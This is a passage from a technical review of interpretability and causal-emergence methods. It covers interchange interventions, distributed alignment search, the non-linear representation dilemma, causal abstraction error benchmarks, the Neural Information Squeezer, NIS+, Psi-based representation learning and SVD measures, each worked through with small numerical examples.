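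A swap tests whether the network uses a value, not only whether the value is present. If a unit carries x + y but doesn't affect the output, a decoder could still read the sum from it, but swapping the unit would leave the output at 6. A swap can also change the output only partway. If a network averages two copies of x + y, swapping one copy gives (3 + 9)/2 + 3 = 9, and the researcher has to find and swap both to get 12.

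One objection to effective information (EI) is that its uniform interventions would put a neural network mostly into states that no input produces. Interchange interventions also avoid this objection because the values they copy all come from real inputs, although the combination of those values with the rest of the base run may still be new to the network.

### Learning where a variable sits

A network may spread a variable over many units that also carry other things. Suppose the adding network has two units, A = S + z and B = S − z, and outputs A. The base (1,2,3) gives A = 6 and B = 0, and the source (4,5,6) gives A = 15 and B = 3. Replacing only S with the source's value should give an output of 9 + 3 = 12. Swapping A gives 15 and swapping B gives 6, so neither unit holds S alone. But S = (A + B)/2 and z = (A − B)/2. Replacing only (A + B)/2 with the source's value gives S = 9 and z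 = 3, so A = 12 and B = 6, and the output is 12.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions automatically. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the procedure, it rotates the base and source activations into new coordinates, copies some of the coordinates from source to base, and rotates back before the network continues. If the columns of a matrix R are k perpendicular directions of length 1, the result is

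new activations = base + R Rᵀ (source − base)

In the example, R has one column, which points equally along A and B. The difference between source and base is (9,3), its projection onto that direction is (6,6), and the new activations are (12,6).

R starts out arbitrary. After each swap, DAS compares the network's output with the high-level model's answer and adjusts R by gradient descent to make them agree. The network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures IIA on new pairs of inputs.

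The researcher still has to supply the high-level model and choose a layer, so DAS tests an existing hypothesis, unlike the algorithms that learn a coarse-graining from time series. *PLOT* (2026) points out that finding the right location can mean fitting a separate alignment at many sites, and proposes matching all the variables to the candidate sites together by comparing the effects of interventions. Wu and colleagues scaled DAS up to large language models in 2023, according to Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026).

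### When the map does the work

A rotation is only one kind of map between activations and variables. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS with any invertible function in its place, and the definition of causal abstraction allows this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit on the map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. Their theorem covers interchange interventions, and it has five assumptions:

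- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

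These conditions are easy to meet. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory when a model has a very large vocabulary, but they cite evidence that language models can produce all their outputs in practice.

The equality circuit shows how a map can create a match. Suppose a network has a hidden layer with two units. D₁ records whether the first two inputs are equal, and D₂ already holds the final answer. The output copies D₂ and ignores D₁, so overwriting D₁ doesn't change the output. A map can keep D₁ and replace D₂ with "D₁ and D₂ are equal", which is true exactly when the last two inputs are equal. In the new coordinates, the layer seems to hold the two equalities that the circuit combines.

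If the first pair is equal and the second is not, then D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 0. Swapping in "the first pair is not equal" from a source and translating back gives D₁ = 0 and D₂ = 1, because the two equalities now agree. The network outputs 1, as the circuit predicts. This works for every pair of inputs, so IIA is 100%, even though the network never uses D₁. The map computes the new answer and writes it into D₂. Geiger and colleagues use the same recoding as an example of an exact transformation. Copying a single rotated direction could not do this, because the recoding is not linear.

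In the general proof, the activations identify the input, so the map can look up the value of any variable in the algorithm. After a swap, the map can set the activations to ones that produce the output the algorithm requires.

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether DAS can learn such maps, using small networks trained on a version of the equality task with vectors as inputs. IIA for the two-equalities algorithm fell substantially in the third layer with rotations but was nearly perfect in all layers with non-linear maps, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the type of map. The most complex maps exceeded 80% IIA even in networks with random weights.

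A second experiment used the Pythia language models, which had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learn the task, but non-linear maps reached 100% on untrained models of every size. The untrained models cannot do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, and the map must have supplied the ability.

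One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the model with 410 million parameters, IIA with rotations rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy during training, while the most complex map scored almost perfectly from the start. This makes rotations look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify that intuition formally. IIA with rotations was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy.

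Linear maps can also mislead. Suppose a network adds three numbers correctly without relying on two of its units, P and Q. P holds x + y, but the output doesn't depend on it. Q is always 0, but the output would increase by 2Q if Q changed. Applying the half-sum swap to P and Q, with the same base and source as before, moves P from 3 to 6 and Q from 0 to 3. The output becomes 6 + 2 × 3 = 12, the value predicted by the high-level account. The output also matches the prediction for every other pair of inputs, so IIA is again 100%, although P has no role in the addition. Makelov and colleagues described such cases in 2024 as interpretability illusions, and Wu and colleagues replied that the illusions may depend on the method of evaluation and the definition of causality.

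Another reply is to test the map on inputs unlike those it learned from. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, IIA was low on the test set, which showed that the map was partly memorised. Geiger and colleagues also argue for judging such questions by generalisation and prediction. This is a good test for flexible maps, but P and Q would pass it. To catch that case, one would have to notice that Q takes values it never has in normal use.

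Because of the theorem, an IIA of 95% is hard to interpret without knowing which maps the search allowed and what IIA the same search gets on a network with random weights. Causal abstraction can still be useful, because researchers don't have to accept every map.

### A benchmark with known answers

Nobody knows the correct high-level account of a trained network in advance, so it is hard to tell whether a high score is right. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues therefore built a benchmark of ten systems with accepted high-level accounts (*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, 2026). The four physical systems are a gas, heat flow in one dimension, heat flow in two dimensions, and a magnet. The two biological systems are a predator–prey population and a network of genes in fly embryos. The three electronic systems are a logic circuit, a transistor circuit, and the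 MOS 6502, an old microprocessor simulated at three levels of detail. The tenth system is a transformer.

For each system, Méloux and colleagues also made invalid versions by changing the account, the map or the system itself. For example, in one version of the processor, a register bit is stuck at 0. They then evaluated over thirty metrics. After rescaling, a metric's error had to be at most 0.10 for a valid account and at least 0.15 for an invalid one.

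Observational metrics compare outputs in normal operation, and functional metrics compare how outputs respond to changes in the inputs. Information-theoretic and representational metrics compare what the internal states encode. Some metrics could be calculated only for a few systems, and several of the others assigned high errors to valid accounts. Only causal metrics, which compare the effects of interventions, reliably separated valid accounts from invalid ones.

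Neither EI nor Psi was among the metrics in the main text or appendices. The information-theoretic group consisted of measures such as probing accuracy, which is how well a simple decoder can read a variable from the internal states. The metrics most similar to closure were two consistency tests, which check whether micro-states with the same macro value have the same macro effects under intervention. The poor results for information-theoretic metrics are therefore not direct evidence against EI or Psi, and neither is meant to measure whether an account is valid.

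The best results came from a new metric, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), which averages the violations of the commuting condition:

CAE = average over interventions of D(account's prediction, translated result from the system)

D is a measure of difference, such as the squared error. One version draws values for the high-level variables and picks a random corresponding micro-state for each. The other draws changes to the system and translates them into changes to the high-level variables. Both often change several variables at once, which can reveal interactions that changing one at a time would miss.

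The values are drawn uniformly, as they are for EI, but the choice of distribution matters less here. A valid account has zero error under any distribution, because it has to agree with the network on every intervention. For an invalid account, the distribution affects the size of the error and the chance of finding it.

CAE also tests the variables that the account leaves out. It overwrites them with noise and counts any effect on the result as an error, since the account implies that they have no influence. But an omitted variable can be part of the mechanism. In the equality network, noise in the second hidden layer would change the output even though the account is valid. Méloux and colleagues declare such variables internal and exempt them from the test. The outcome therefore depends partly on the researcher's judgement about which units carry the effects of the mapped variables and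 which should be inert.

Most of the ten systems had no variables left to perturb, so the test checked nothing in them. The exceptions are the logic circuit and the gene network according to one appendix, but according to another, the logic circuit has no such variables either. The evidence for the test comes mainly from two experiments designed to require it.

The gas example suggests how CAE behaves when an account is only approximately right. At low density, the error in predicting pressure from volume and temperature was 0.02 for the ideal gas law and 0.01 for the van der Waals equation, which accounts for the size and attraction of the molecules. As density rose, the ideal gas law's error climbed steadily, while the van der Waals equation's error stayed below 0.05 for longer. Both errors eventually approached 1. Physicists would expect this pattern, although each value comes from only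 ten samples.

In four of the ten systems, including the gas and the processor, the simulator outputs the macro variables directly and the map leaves them unchanged. These cases test whether two models agree on the same quantities, which is easier than finding variables in a network's activations.

### Six accounts that are wrong in subtle ways

Méloux and colleagues also designed six invalid accounts that predict correctly when nobody intervenes, or fail only under particular interventions. They ran each metric 100 times on the valid and the invalid version and tested whether the scores differed.

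| The system | The invalid account | IIA | CAE without the test of left-over variables | CAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A resource changes the final number of prey | Only the initial populations matter | missed | missed | detected |
| y is on if m is on, or if exactly one of a and b is on | Only m matters | missed | missed | detected |
| m = 2x and z = m + 3 | m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3 | missed | detected | detected |
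| m = 2x + 1 and y = 3x + 2 | y = 1.5m + 0.5 | detected | detected | detected |
| y is on if m is at least 2, and m is only ever 0 or 2 | y is on if m is at least 1 | detected | detected | detected |
| m = 2x + 1 and y = 1.5m + 0.5 | y = 3x + 2 | missed | detected | detected |

In the second case, a and b normally have no effect because they are both off. Switching either one on turns y on even when m is off. An experimenter who changes only m will never discover this, so only the full CAE detects it.

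The third case shows a difference between IIA and CAE. Setting m to 6 gives z = 9 in the system but z = 7 in the account, so CAE detects an error. An interchange intervention using a source with x = 3 sets m to 6 in the system and 9 in the account, and z is 9 in both. IIA never compares the two values of m. The account would be correct if its m meant 1.5 times the system's m, so one could reasonably attribute the error to the map between the variables rather than to the account's mechanism.

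The last two results for IIA are the opposite of what its usual definition implies. IIA should miss the fifth error, because no source input produces m = 1, the value on which the system and the account disagree. It should detect the sixth, because copying m from a source changes y in the system but not in the account. The discrepancy may come from how the benchmark samples the source runs. The results are therefore better evidence for testing left-over variables than for a general ranking of IIA and CAE.

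### How many interventions a test needs

For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough for CAE to detect the invalid account almost every time. The gas needed more because its measurements vary a lot from run to run. The test of left-over variables can also slow detection. In the fifth case, the added noise sometimes disturbed the valid version too, which made it harder to tell apart from the invalid one.

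The number depends on how often an account goes wrong. To study this, Méloux and colleagues used Tracr, which compiles short algorithms into transformer weights. The algorithm ranks the numbers in a sequence by size. The invalid account is correct except that it gives the first number the highest rank when it should have the lowest. If the sequence has ℓ different numbers in random order, the first is the smallest with probability 1/ℓ.

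Méloux and colleagues calculate that detecting the error with 95% power takes about 2.5ℓ interventions for sequences of ℓ numbers, and their measurements for lengths 2 to 15 closely matched this. A simple check gives similar figures. A 95% chance of drawing at least one sequence that reveals the error requires 4.3 draws for two numbers and 43 for fifteen, or 2.2 to 2.9 times the length.

The number of interventions needed therefore depends on how rare the error is, not on the size of the transformer. This is encouraging for large models, but 30 interventions are too few to reliably catch rarer errors. Detecting an error that occurs on one input in a thousand would take about 3,000. The compiled transformer is also an easy case, because its correct account is exact. An account of a trained network will usually have some error, and the researcher has to decide how much is acceptable.

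Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that CAE evaluates a given account and map but doesn't prevent someone from making the map complicated enough to pass, the problem Sutter and colleagues raised. Assigning separate parts to each variable and testing the leftover parts makes this harder but not impossible. All the high-level accounts in the benchmark are deterministic, so it provides little evidence about accounts that include chance. The choice of systems and errors is also open to debate, and Méloux and colleagues suggest blind evaluations and contributions from other researchers.

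### A valid account can be causally weaker

A high-level account that passes these tests is valid, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of the interventions it covers. A valid account is not necessarily causally stronger than the detailed description. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit is a valid, though not very useful, interpretation of itself. This interpretation has no error, but it also has no causal advantage over the circuit.

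Validity and EI can also give opposite verdicts on Markov chains.

| Chain | Grouping | Valid abstraction | EI before and after (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 mix at random, 4 stays put | {1,2,3}, {4} | yes | 0.81 → 1 |
| a, b, c and d follow one another in a cycle | {a,c}, {b,d} | yes | 2 → 1 |
| x leads to y, which sometimes leads to z | {x,y}, {z} | no | 0.73 → 0.76 |

In the cycle, the two groups alternate no matter which member the experimenter sets, so the abstraction is exact. But the grouping halves EI and leaves Hoel's newer score at 1. In the last chain, the grouping raises EI, but the abstraction is invalid because x and y have different effects.

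The same distinction applies to the network that adds three numbers. If swaps show that a group of units holds x + y, a researcher can use the simple account to predict the effect of changing that sum. But changing the sum means overwriting those units, and a complete description of the units would predict the effect just as well.

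## Algorithms that search for the macro variable

Effective information (EI), Psi, closure and causal abstraction are all ways to evaluate a macro variable that someone has already proposed. If a system has few states, a computer can find one by scoring every grouping of them. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways and eight in 4,140, but 16 states, the number that four binary units have, can be grouped in 10,480,142,147 ways. The search is harder still with continuous measurements, because any function of them is a candidate.

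Researchers have written algorithms that search for good candidates for the macro variable. Some of these train a neural network to study another system, such as a flock or a brain. The network learns from recordings of that system, and the macro variable is part of what it learns. Distributed alignment search and Barnett and Seth's search for closed projections are related methods that use other criteria.

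### The Neural Information Squeezer

In *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence*, Zhang and Liu (2022) search for the macro variable with the highest EI, using only a recording of the micro-state. They require the macro variable to predict the next micro-state with only a small error, which excludes constants. A constant follows the rule "stay the same", which would otherwise score highly because their version of EI is calculated over a range that includes values that never occur.

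If the micro-state consists of p measurements, the method works as follows:

1. An encoder turns the p measurements into p new numbers without losing any information.
2. The first q of these numbers become the macro variable, and the encoder drops the rest.
3. A second network, the dynamics learner, predicts the next macro value from the present one.
4. A decoder fills the p − q empty places with normally distributed random numbers and runs the encoder backwards, which gives a prediction of the next micro-state.
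5. Training adjusts the networks to bring this prediction closer to the actual next micro-state.

Zhang and Liu repeat the procedure for each possible q and choose the one with the highest EI per dimension.

The encoder splits its input into two halves, then multiplies and shifts the first half by amounts calculated from the second. The halves then swap roles. The encoder is invertible because each step leaves one half unchanged, so one can recalculate the amounts from that half and undo the step. For example, an encoder could turn two sensor readings, 5.3 and 4.7, into their mean, 5.0, and half their difference, 0.3. If the sensors measure the same quantity with opposite errors, the mean is the macro variable and the difference is noise.

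To calculate EI for continuous variables, Zhang and Liu set each macro dimension to values spread evenly between −L and L. They treat the dynamics learner's output as the centre of a normal distribution whose width is its typical error. In one dimension, this gives

EI ≈ ln(2L × slope / (4.13 × error))

where the slope is how strongly the output responds to the input, and 4.13 is √(2πe). The fraction is roughly the number of outputs that one can tell apart. With several dimensions, EI tends to grow with their number, so Zhang and Liu divide it by q. Dropping a noisy dimension then raises the average, as long as the remaining ones still predict the micro-state.

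The Squeezer was tested on three systems with known answers. The first is a weight on a spring, whose position and velocity two sensors measure with exactly opposite errors. The Squeezer recovered the true position and velocity from the four readings, while an ordinary network with as many parameters did not. EI per dimension was highest at q = 2, the correct number of dimensions. The second system is a chain in which seven states move randomly among themselves and an eighth always leads back to itself. The Squeezer correctly separated the eighth from the others. The third is a network of four binary units, where the Squeezer sorted the 16 states into the same four groups that Hoel and his co-authors had used.

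Finding one particular grouping out of ten billion is impressive, but the data made it easier. Zhang and Liu drew the binary network's starting states evenly from all 16, so the recording had the uniform distribution that EI assumes, which recordings of real systems rarely have. Zhang and Liu also say that the method works only on small datasets, because invertible networks are hard to train on large ones, and that it needs a separate training run for each q.

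A more basic problem is that the score depends on the macro variable's units. With L = 10, a slope of 1 and an error of 0.1, the formula gives an EI of 3.9 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). If the encoder expresses the same variable in units ten times as large, the error becomes 0.01 and EI rises to 6.2 nats, because interventions between −10 and 10 now cover ten times as wide a range of that variable. Zhang and Liu measure causal emergence by subtracting the micro level's EI per dimension from the macro level's, which removes L but not the effect of units. The prediction error doesn't determine the units either, since the decoder can undo any rescaling. Their printed formula for the difference also omits a factor of one half, which gives noise twice its proper weight.

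The micro level in this comparison is also a trained network, with q equal to p. If its errors are 20% larger than necessary because it is harder to train, that alone makes the macro level appear to gain 0.18 nats per dimension.

The requirement to predict the micro-state also excludes some variables that are emergent by other definitions. For example, the persistent parity of two otherwise random units has a Psi of 1 bit but doesn't help to predict either unit, so the Squeezer's training would not favour it.

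### Adding EI to the training objective

The original Squeezer calculates EI only after training. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) introduces a successor, NIS+, that maximises EI during training.

EI is high when the next macro-state reveals which macro-state came before it. NIS+ therefore adds a network that works backwards, estimating the present macro-state from the next one. Training minimises

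loss = Σ w × (error in recovering the present macro-state) + λ × (error in predicting the next micro-state)

where λ sets the balance between the two aims. Reducing the first error raises a lower limit on the mutual information between successive macro-states. The weights w turn this into EI by imitating a uniform intervention. Each weight is the frequency a macro-state would have under uniform interventions, divided by its estimated frequency in the recording. If one of two macro-states occurs only 1% of the time, each of its observations has a weight of 50, while observations of the other have a weight of about 0.5. The backward network only helps to shape the encoder, and Yang and colleagues do not use it after training.

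Reweighting is easier than intervening, but it cannot supply macro-states that are missing from the recording, and a few heavily weighted observations can dominate the result. Yang and colleagues also assume that the recording includes every relevant variable. The problem with units remains, because the encoder can reduce the first error by shrinking the macro variable's values.

### Results on epidemics, flocks and brains

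Yang and colleagues first simulated an epidemic. The true macro-state is the share of people who are susceptible and the share who are infected, and the micro-state contains two noisy copies of each. NIS+ predicted ten steps ahead more accurately than the original Squeezer, an ordinary network and a variational autoencoder (a network that compresses and then reconstructs data). It also did best when the training data left out cases with fewer than a third of people susceptible. This is good evidence that NIS+ forecasts well, whatever one thinks of EI. The invertible encoder also seems to matter, because the competing networks still did worse after Yang and colleagues added the backward network and the weights to them.

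Yang and colleagues also compared their measure of emergence with Psi. Their measure was positive even at very low noise, while Psi became positive only at higher noise levels. They consider their result more reasonable because NIS+ recovered macro-dynamics close to the true ones, which are deterministic and so should have a higher EI than the noisy micro-dynamics. But when there is little noise, the two copies of each share are almost identical and uncorrected Psi counts the same information twice, so a fair comparison would use the corrected version.

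The second simulation has 16 birds in two groups that turn at different rates. Each bird has a position and a velocity in two dimensions, so the micro-state has 64 numbers. Emergence was highest with eight macro dimensions, four of which depended mainly on the first group and four on the second. NIS+ therefore separated the two groups without being given each bird's group.

In this simulation, random turns by the birds reduced emergence, while errors in measuring their positions increased it, up to the point where predictions became unreliable. Yang and colleagues explain that coarse-graining can remove measurement errors but not randomness in the birds' own behaviour. This makes sense, but it also means that the same flock can show more emergence when its positions are measured less accurately.

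Yang and colleagues analysed brain scans of 830 people watching the same film clip. They reduced each scan to 100 brain regions, then trained their model on 800 of the people and tested it on the other 30. Emergence was highest with a single macro dimension, which depended most on visual areas. In 50 people at rest, it was highest with seven dimensions.

The case for a single dimension is weaker than the emergence score suggests. With 27 dimensions, NIS+ had a negative score, yet its errors on the test group grew more slowly over several steps than with one dimension. Yang and colleagues suggest that the 27-dimensional model overfitted. Overfitting usually makes predictions for new people worse, but it might not here, because the new people were watching the same clip and a model could have learned the sequence of scenes. The single macro variable could also be tracking the clip, so a better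 test would use a different one.

Yang and colleagues warn that NIS+ needs a lot of data and can wrongly identify emergence if training is insufficient. They accept results only when the average prediction error is below 0.3 standard deviations, a threshold they chose after seeing how the error changed with noise in their experiments.

### Learning macro variables with Psi

*Learning diverse causally emergent representations from time series data* (McSharry, Kaplanis and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to find macro variables with a high Psi. The method doesn't require the macro variable to predict the micro-state, so it can find a parity that the Squeezer would miss.

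The network calculates a macro variable from the micro-state. Other networks, called critics, estimate the mutual information terms in Psi. One critic estimates how much information the macro variable carries about its own future, and each part of the system has its own critic. Training alternates between improving the critics and changing the macro variable to raise the estimated Psi. The estimates are differentiable, so one can calculate how a small change in any of the network's weights would affect them.

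The network can also raise the estimated Psi by exploiting the critics' errors. If a critic underestimates the information in a part, the calculation of Psi subtracts too little. McSharry and colleagues therefore train the critics before the main training and update them more often than the macro variable. After training, they freeze the macro variable, train the critics again and recalculate Psi with a correction for double-counting. They accept the variable as emergent only if the result is positive.

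This check relies on the claim that the critics' estimates never exceed the true mutual information. The estimator is

estimate = average critic score for real pairs − ln(average of e^score for random pairs)

where the method limits e^score to between e⁻⁵ and e⁵. A critic that gives every pair a score of 10 would then produce an estimate of 10 − 5 = 5 nats, even for unrelated variables. The estimates were accurate in a test with a known answer, so this didn't happen there, but it means that the method has no general guarantee against overestimates.

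That test uses strings of six bits. The parity of the first five bits stays the same from one step to the next with probability 0.99, and so does the sixth bit. The parity has a Psi of 0.92 bits, but the sixth bit has a Psi of 0 because it is one of the parts. The method learned the parity and estimated its Psi correctly. When McSharry and colleagues trained the network only to predict its own future, it learned the sixth bit instead. A standard recurrent network also learned only the sixth bit. This makes a good case for Psi as a training objective, since ordinary prediction missed half of the available information.

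To find a second macro variable, McSharry and colleagues train another network and subtract a diversity term, the mutual information between the new variable and the first one. With the bit strings, this produced a variable they had not planned for, the parity of all six bits. It persists with probability 0.98, which gives a Psi of 0.86 bits. The new variable persists only because the first parity and the sixth bit both do, although they present it as a discovery about the system. Similarly, the parity of two memory cells has a positive Psi even though the cells don't interact. The diversity term ensures that the variables are statistically independent, but not that each describes a different mechanism.

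In the Game of Life, McSharry and colleagues used a single glider, a pattern that moves diagonally while cycling through four shapes. A decoder identified the glider's current shape from the learned macro variable 53% of the time, compared with 25% by chance and 35% after training for prediction only. It could not identify the glider's position.

They also found variables with a positive corrected Psi in three kinds of brain recording. The values were 1.2 for electrodes on a macaque's brain, 2.6 for magnetic recordings of people's brains and 3.3 for brain scans. For the same scans, a standard network trained to predict brain activity learned a representation with a corrected Psi of −28. Corrected Psi therefore depends heavily on the choice of macro variable.

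In the macaque data, the original design repeatedly found no emergent variables. McSharry and colleagues then added shortcuts that pass the input directly to later layers, and the method found some. They had reason to expect a positive result because Rosas and colleagues had already found one in similar recordings. In a system nobody has studied before, changing the design until it finds emergent variables would be a form of selection for positive results.

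Each experiment ran on a single graphics processor in under two hours. But the method needs one critic for each part, so a layer of 4,000 units would need 4,000 critics. A single shared critic used less compute but worked less well.

### When the transition matrix is known

If the transition matrix is available, no network needs to learn the dynamics, and the only task is to find a good grouping of states. A greedy algorithm tries merging each pair of states, keeps the merger that raises EI most, and repeats until no merger raises it further. For 16 states, this takes at most 680 calculations of EI, whereas checking every grouping would take about ten billion. Brennan Klein and Hoel applied this approach to graphs in 2020, treating the links as the transition probabilities of a random walker.

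The algorithm can stop too early. Suppose that eight states form groups of three, three and two, and that each state leads to every member of its own group, including itself, with equal probability. EI is 1.561 bits for the eight states and 1.585 bits for the three groups. But merging any two states lowers EI, to 1.557 bits at best, so the algorithm stops before merging any states and misses the three groups.

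Spectral grouping, which Klein and Hoel also developed with a colleague, avoids this by using the whole matrix at once. It represents each state as a point in space using the matrix's eigenvectors, which are patterns of values across the states that one step of the chain only rescales, and then groups nearby points. In the eight-state example, each eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue has the same value for all members of a group, so the members fall on the same point and the groups are easy to find. The calculation takes on the order of n³ operations for n states. The method assumes that states that belong together have similar positions, which may not be true of the grouping with the highest EI.

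Both methods need the full transition matrix, which has about a trillion entries for only twenty binary units. If researchers have to estimate the matrix from a recording, they also have little or no data for most of the transitions. These methods can handle much larger graphs than networks of interacting units, because each node in a graph is only one state.

### Measuring emergence without a grouping

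In *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD*, Jiang Zhang and four co-authors measure how much grouping states could improve a chain without first searching for a grouping. They start by observing that EI is highest when a chain is reversible, meaning each state leads with certainty to a different successor.

Their measure uses the singular values of the transition matrix, which indicate how strongly the matrix passes on differences between states in each of several independent directions. A singular value of zero marks a redundant direction. The sum of the singular values, Γ, reaches its maximum of N for a reversible chain with N states. If r singular values are above zero, the degree of emergence is

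degree = Γ/r − Γ/N

This is the average over the useful directions minus the average over all of them.

| Chain with four states | Singular values | Γ | Degree | Best possible gain in EI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 mix at random, 4 stays put | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 1, 2 and 3 lead to 1, 4 stays put | 1.73, 1, 0, 0 | 2.73 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Each state leads to the next in a cycle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
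| Every state leads to every state equally often | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

The last row is a serious problem for the measure. The chain is pure noise and no grouping of it has any EI, but it has the highest degree of emergence in the table. This is because the formula gives a higher score when redundant directions are removed, even if nothing useful is left.

The degree can also exceed the improvement that any grouping achieves. For Hoel's network of six logic gates, the degree is 2.23, but grouping the 64 states into eight raises the average from 0.32 to 1, an improvement of 0.68. No grouping can do better, because no Markov chain can have an average above 1.

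Zhang and his co-authors argue that their framework is equivalent to maximising EI. They prove that EI lies between log Γ − log N and 2 log Γ, but the lower bound adds no information because it is never above zero and EI is never negative. Their numerical results are stronger evidence, because EI and log Γ rose together in most of the matrices they generated, and grouping states along the directions with the largest singular values gave almost the same macro chains as in Hoel's examples. Liu and Zhang describe EI and reversibility as measures suited to different questions, with values that are not interchangeable. Their description fits the table better than equivalence does.

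In practice, noise makes singular values that would otherwise be zero slightly positive, so the researcher has to choose a threshold and count only the values above it. For a random graph with 100 nodes in five communities, the singular values dropped sharply after the fifth, and a threshold of 0.3 recovered the correct number of communities. Without a sharp drop, the result depends on the threshold. A full calculation again takes on the order of N³ operations. *SVD-based Causal Emergence for Gaussian Iterative Systems* (2025) adapts the method to continuous systems with normally distributed noise, whose states can't all be listed in a matrix.

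### High scores in noise

Any algorithm that tries many macro variables and keeps the best will find some that score well by chance. Suppose that 20 units switch on and off like independent coin tosses, and someone records 100 steps. Each subset of the units has a parity, which is whether an odd or even number of them are on, so there are about a million parities to try. None of them predicts its own future, but the best-scoring one will probably either keep its value in about 74 or 75 of the 100 steps or change it in that many. It will appear to carry almost 0.2 bits of information about its own future, but it would carry almost none in a second recording.

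Testing on new data is therefore essential, and the new data should be independent of the old. Successive moments in a recording resemble each other, so it is better to set aside whole recordings than individual time steps. The 2025 workshop paper *Causal Emergent Representation Learning Under Distribution Shift in Critical Care Time Series* went further by training models on each of two datasets of intensive-care patients and testing them on the other. The paper distinguishes "perceived" emergence, which a model finds in its familiar data, from "true" emergence, which persists in new data, and reports that its models showed both. Such tests can help detect overfitting, but a flaw in the measure can still give a variable a high score on new data.

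A second safeguard is to run the same search on shuffled data. Shuffling the time steps destroys every connection between present and future, so anything the search still finds is due to chance. The researcher has to repeat the complete search, including the choice of dimension. Scoring the original macro variable on shuffled data is not enough, because that variable was never fitted to the shuffled data. McSharry and colleagues report no shuffled control. Their retrained critics protect against variables that score well because of particular critics' errors, but not against accidental patterns in the recording, unless the retraining also uses new data.

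For slowly changing systems, a full shuffle is too weak a control, because almost anything that persists will score higher than the shuffled data. A stricter control shifts each part's recording by a different amount of time, which preserves how well each part predicts itself but destroys coordination between the parts. In McSharry and colleagues' bit strings, the parity would stop persisting, which would confirm that it depends on coordination. The parity of two unconnected memory cells would keep its high Psi, which would show that no coordination was necessary.

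### Estimators, time steps and dimensions

Even without a search, the score depends on how one estimates mutual information. Rajpal and Goodman use a formula that assumes normally distributed variables. For the parity in the bit strings, which persists with probability 0.99, this formula would give 2.33 bits instead of 0.92, although a binary variable can carry at most 1 bit. The assumption is more reasonable for continuous activations, but the formula still reduces each relationship to a correlation.

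Small samples cause a different error. The simplest estimate of mutual information uses the observed frequencies as probabilities. For two unrelated binary variables observed N times, this estimate is too high by about 0.72/N bits on average. The error is only 0.007 bits for 100 observations, but Psi subtracts one such estimate for each part. With 500 units, the errors total 3.6 bits, enough to hide a real effect.

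Some studies compute Psi for a representation that a network has learned for another purpose, instead of searching for one with a high Psi. *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) does this and divides each Psi by the absolute value of Psi after the first pass through the training data. This makes networks easier to compare but exaggerates changes when the first value is close to zero. A rise of 0.2 in Psi becomes a rise of 2 if the first value is −0.1, but only 0.02 if it is −10.

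Measured emergence also depends on the interval between measurements. For the average of ten independent units whose successive values have a correlation of 0.9, Psi is 0.59 bits over one step but about 0.005 bits over ten. In Yang and colleagues' epidemic simulation, both measures of emergence were highest when the noise was about as large as the time step, so a different time step might have moved the peak.

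The number of macro dimensions also affects the result. McSharry and colleagues fix it in advance, at one for the bit strings and three for the brain recordings. NIS+ compares several values and keeps the best, which adds another round of selection. Researchers can limit the effect of this selection by choosing the estimator, time step and range of dimensions before the search, or by showing that the search finds the same macro variable when these choices change.

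## What the measures show as small networks learn

Researchers can record or overwrite every unit in a small network at any stage of training, so they can follow a measure of emergence from start to finish. The earliest study of this kind tracked effective information (EI), and a later one tracked synergy and redundancy among units. The most recent studies track Psi and are the only ones that test a macro variable.

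### Effective information in two small classifiers

Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, measured how much each layer of a network affects the next. They set every unit in a layer to an independent random value, drawn uniformly from the range of its activation function, and recorded the next layer's response. They sorted the activations into bins and calculated the mutual information between the two layers. The procedure uses no real data, so the result depends only on the weights and the activation function. Marrow and colleagues consider this an advantage because generalisation concerns inputs the network has not yet seen.

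For a single connection, EI is highest at a moderate weight. For a connection into a sigmoid unit (one that squashes its input into the range 0 to 1), the peak is at a weight of e, or about 2.7. If the weight is close to zero, the output stays near 0.5 whatever the sending unit's value. If the weight is 20, about four fifths of the sending unit's values push the output above 0.98, so those values are hard to tell apart. The height of the peak depends on the number of bins. A ReLU unit (one that outputs zero for negative inputs and copies positive ones) with a weight of 1 passes its input on unchanged, so EI is 3 bits with 8 bins and 6 bits with 64.

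When several connections meet, they can interfere with one another. To account for this, Marrow and colleagues write EI as sensitivity minus degeneracy, two terms that resemble Hoel's determinism and degeneracy. Sensitivity is the total of what each connection transmits when all the other inputs are zero. Suppose that A and B are each on or off at random and C is their sum. When B is zero, C equals A, and when A is zero, C equals B, so each connection transmits 1 bit and sensitivity is 2 bits. When both vary, a sum of 1 doesn't show which of them is on, so EI is only 1.5 bits and degeneracy is 0.5 bits.

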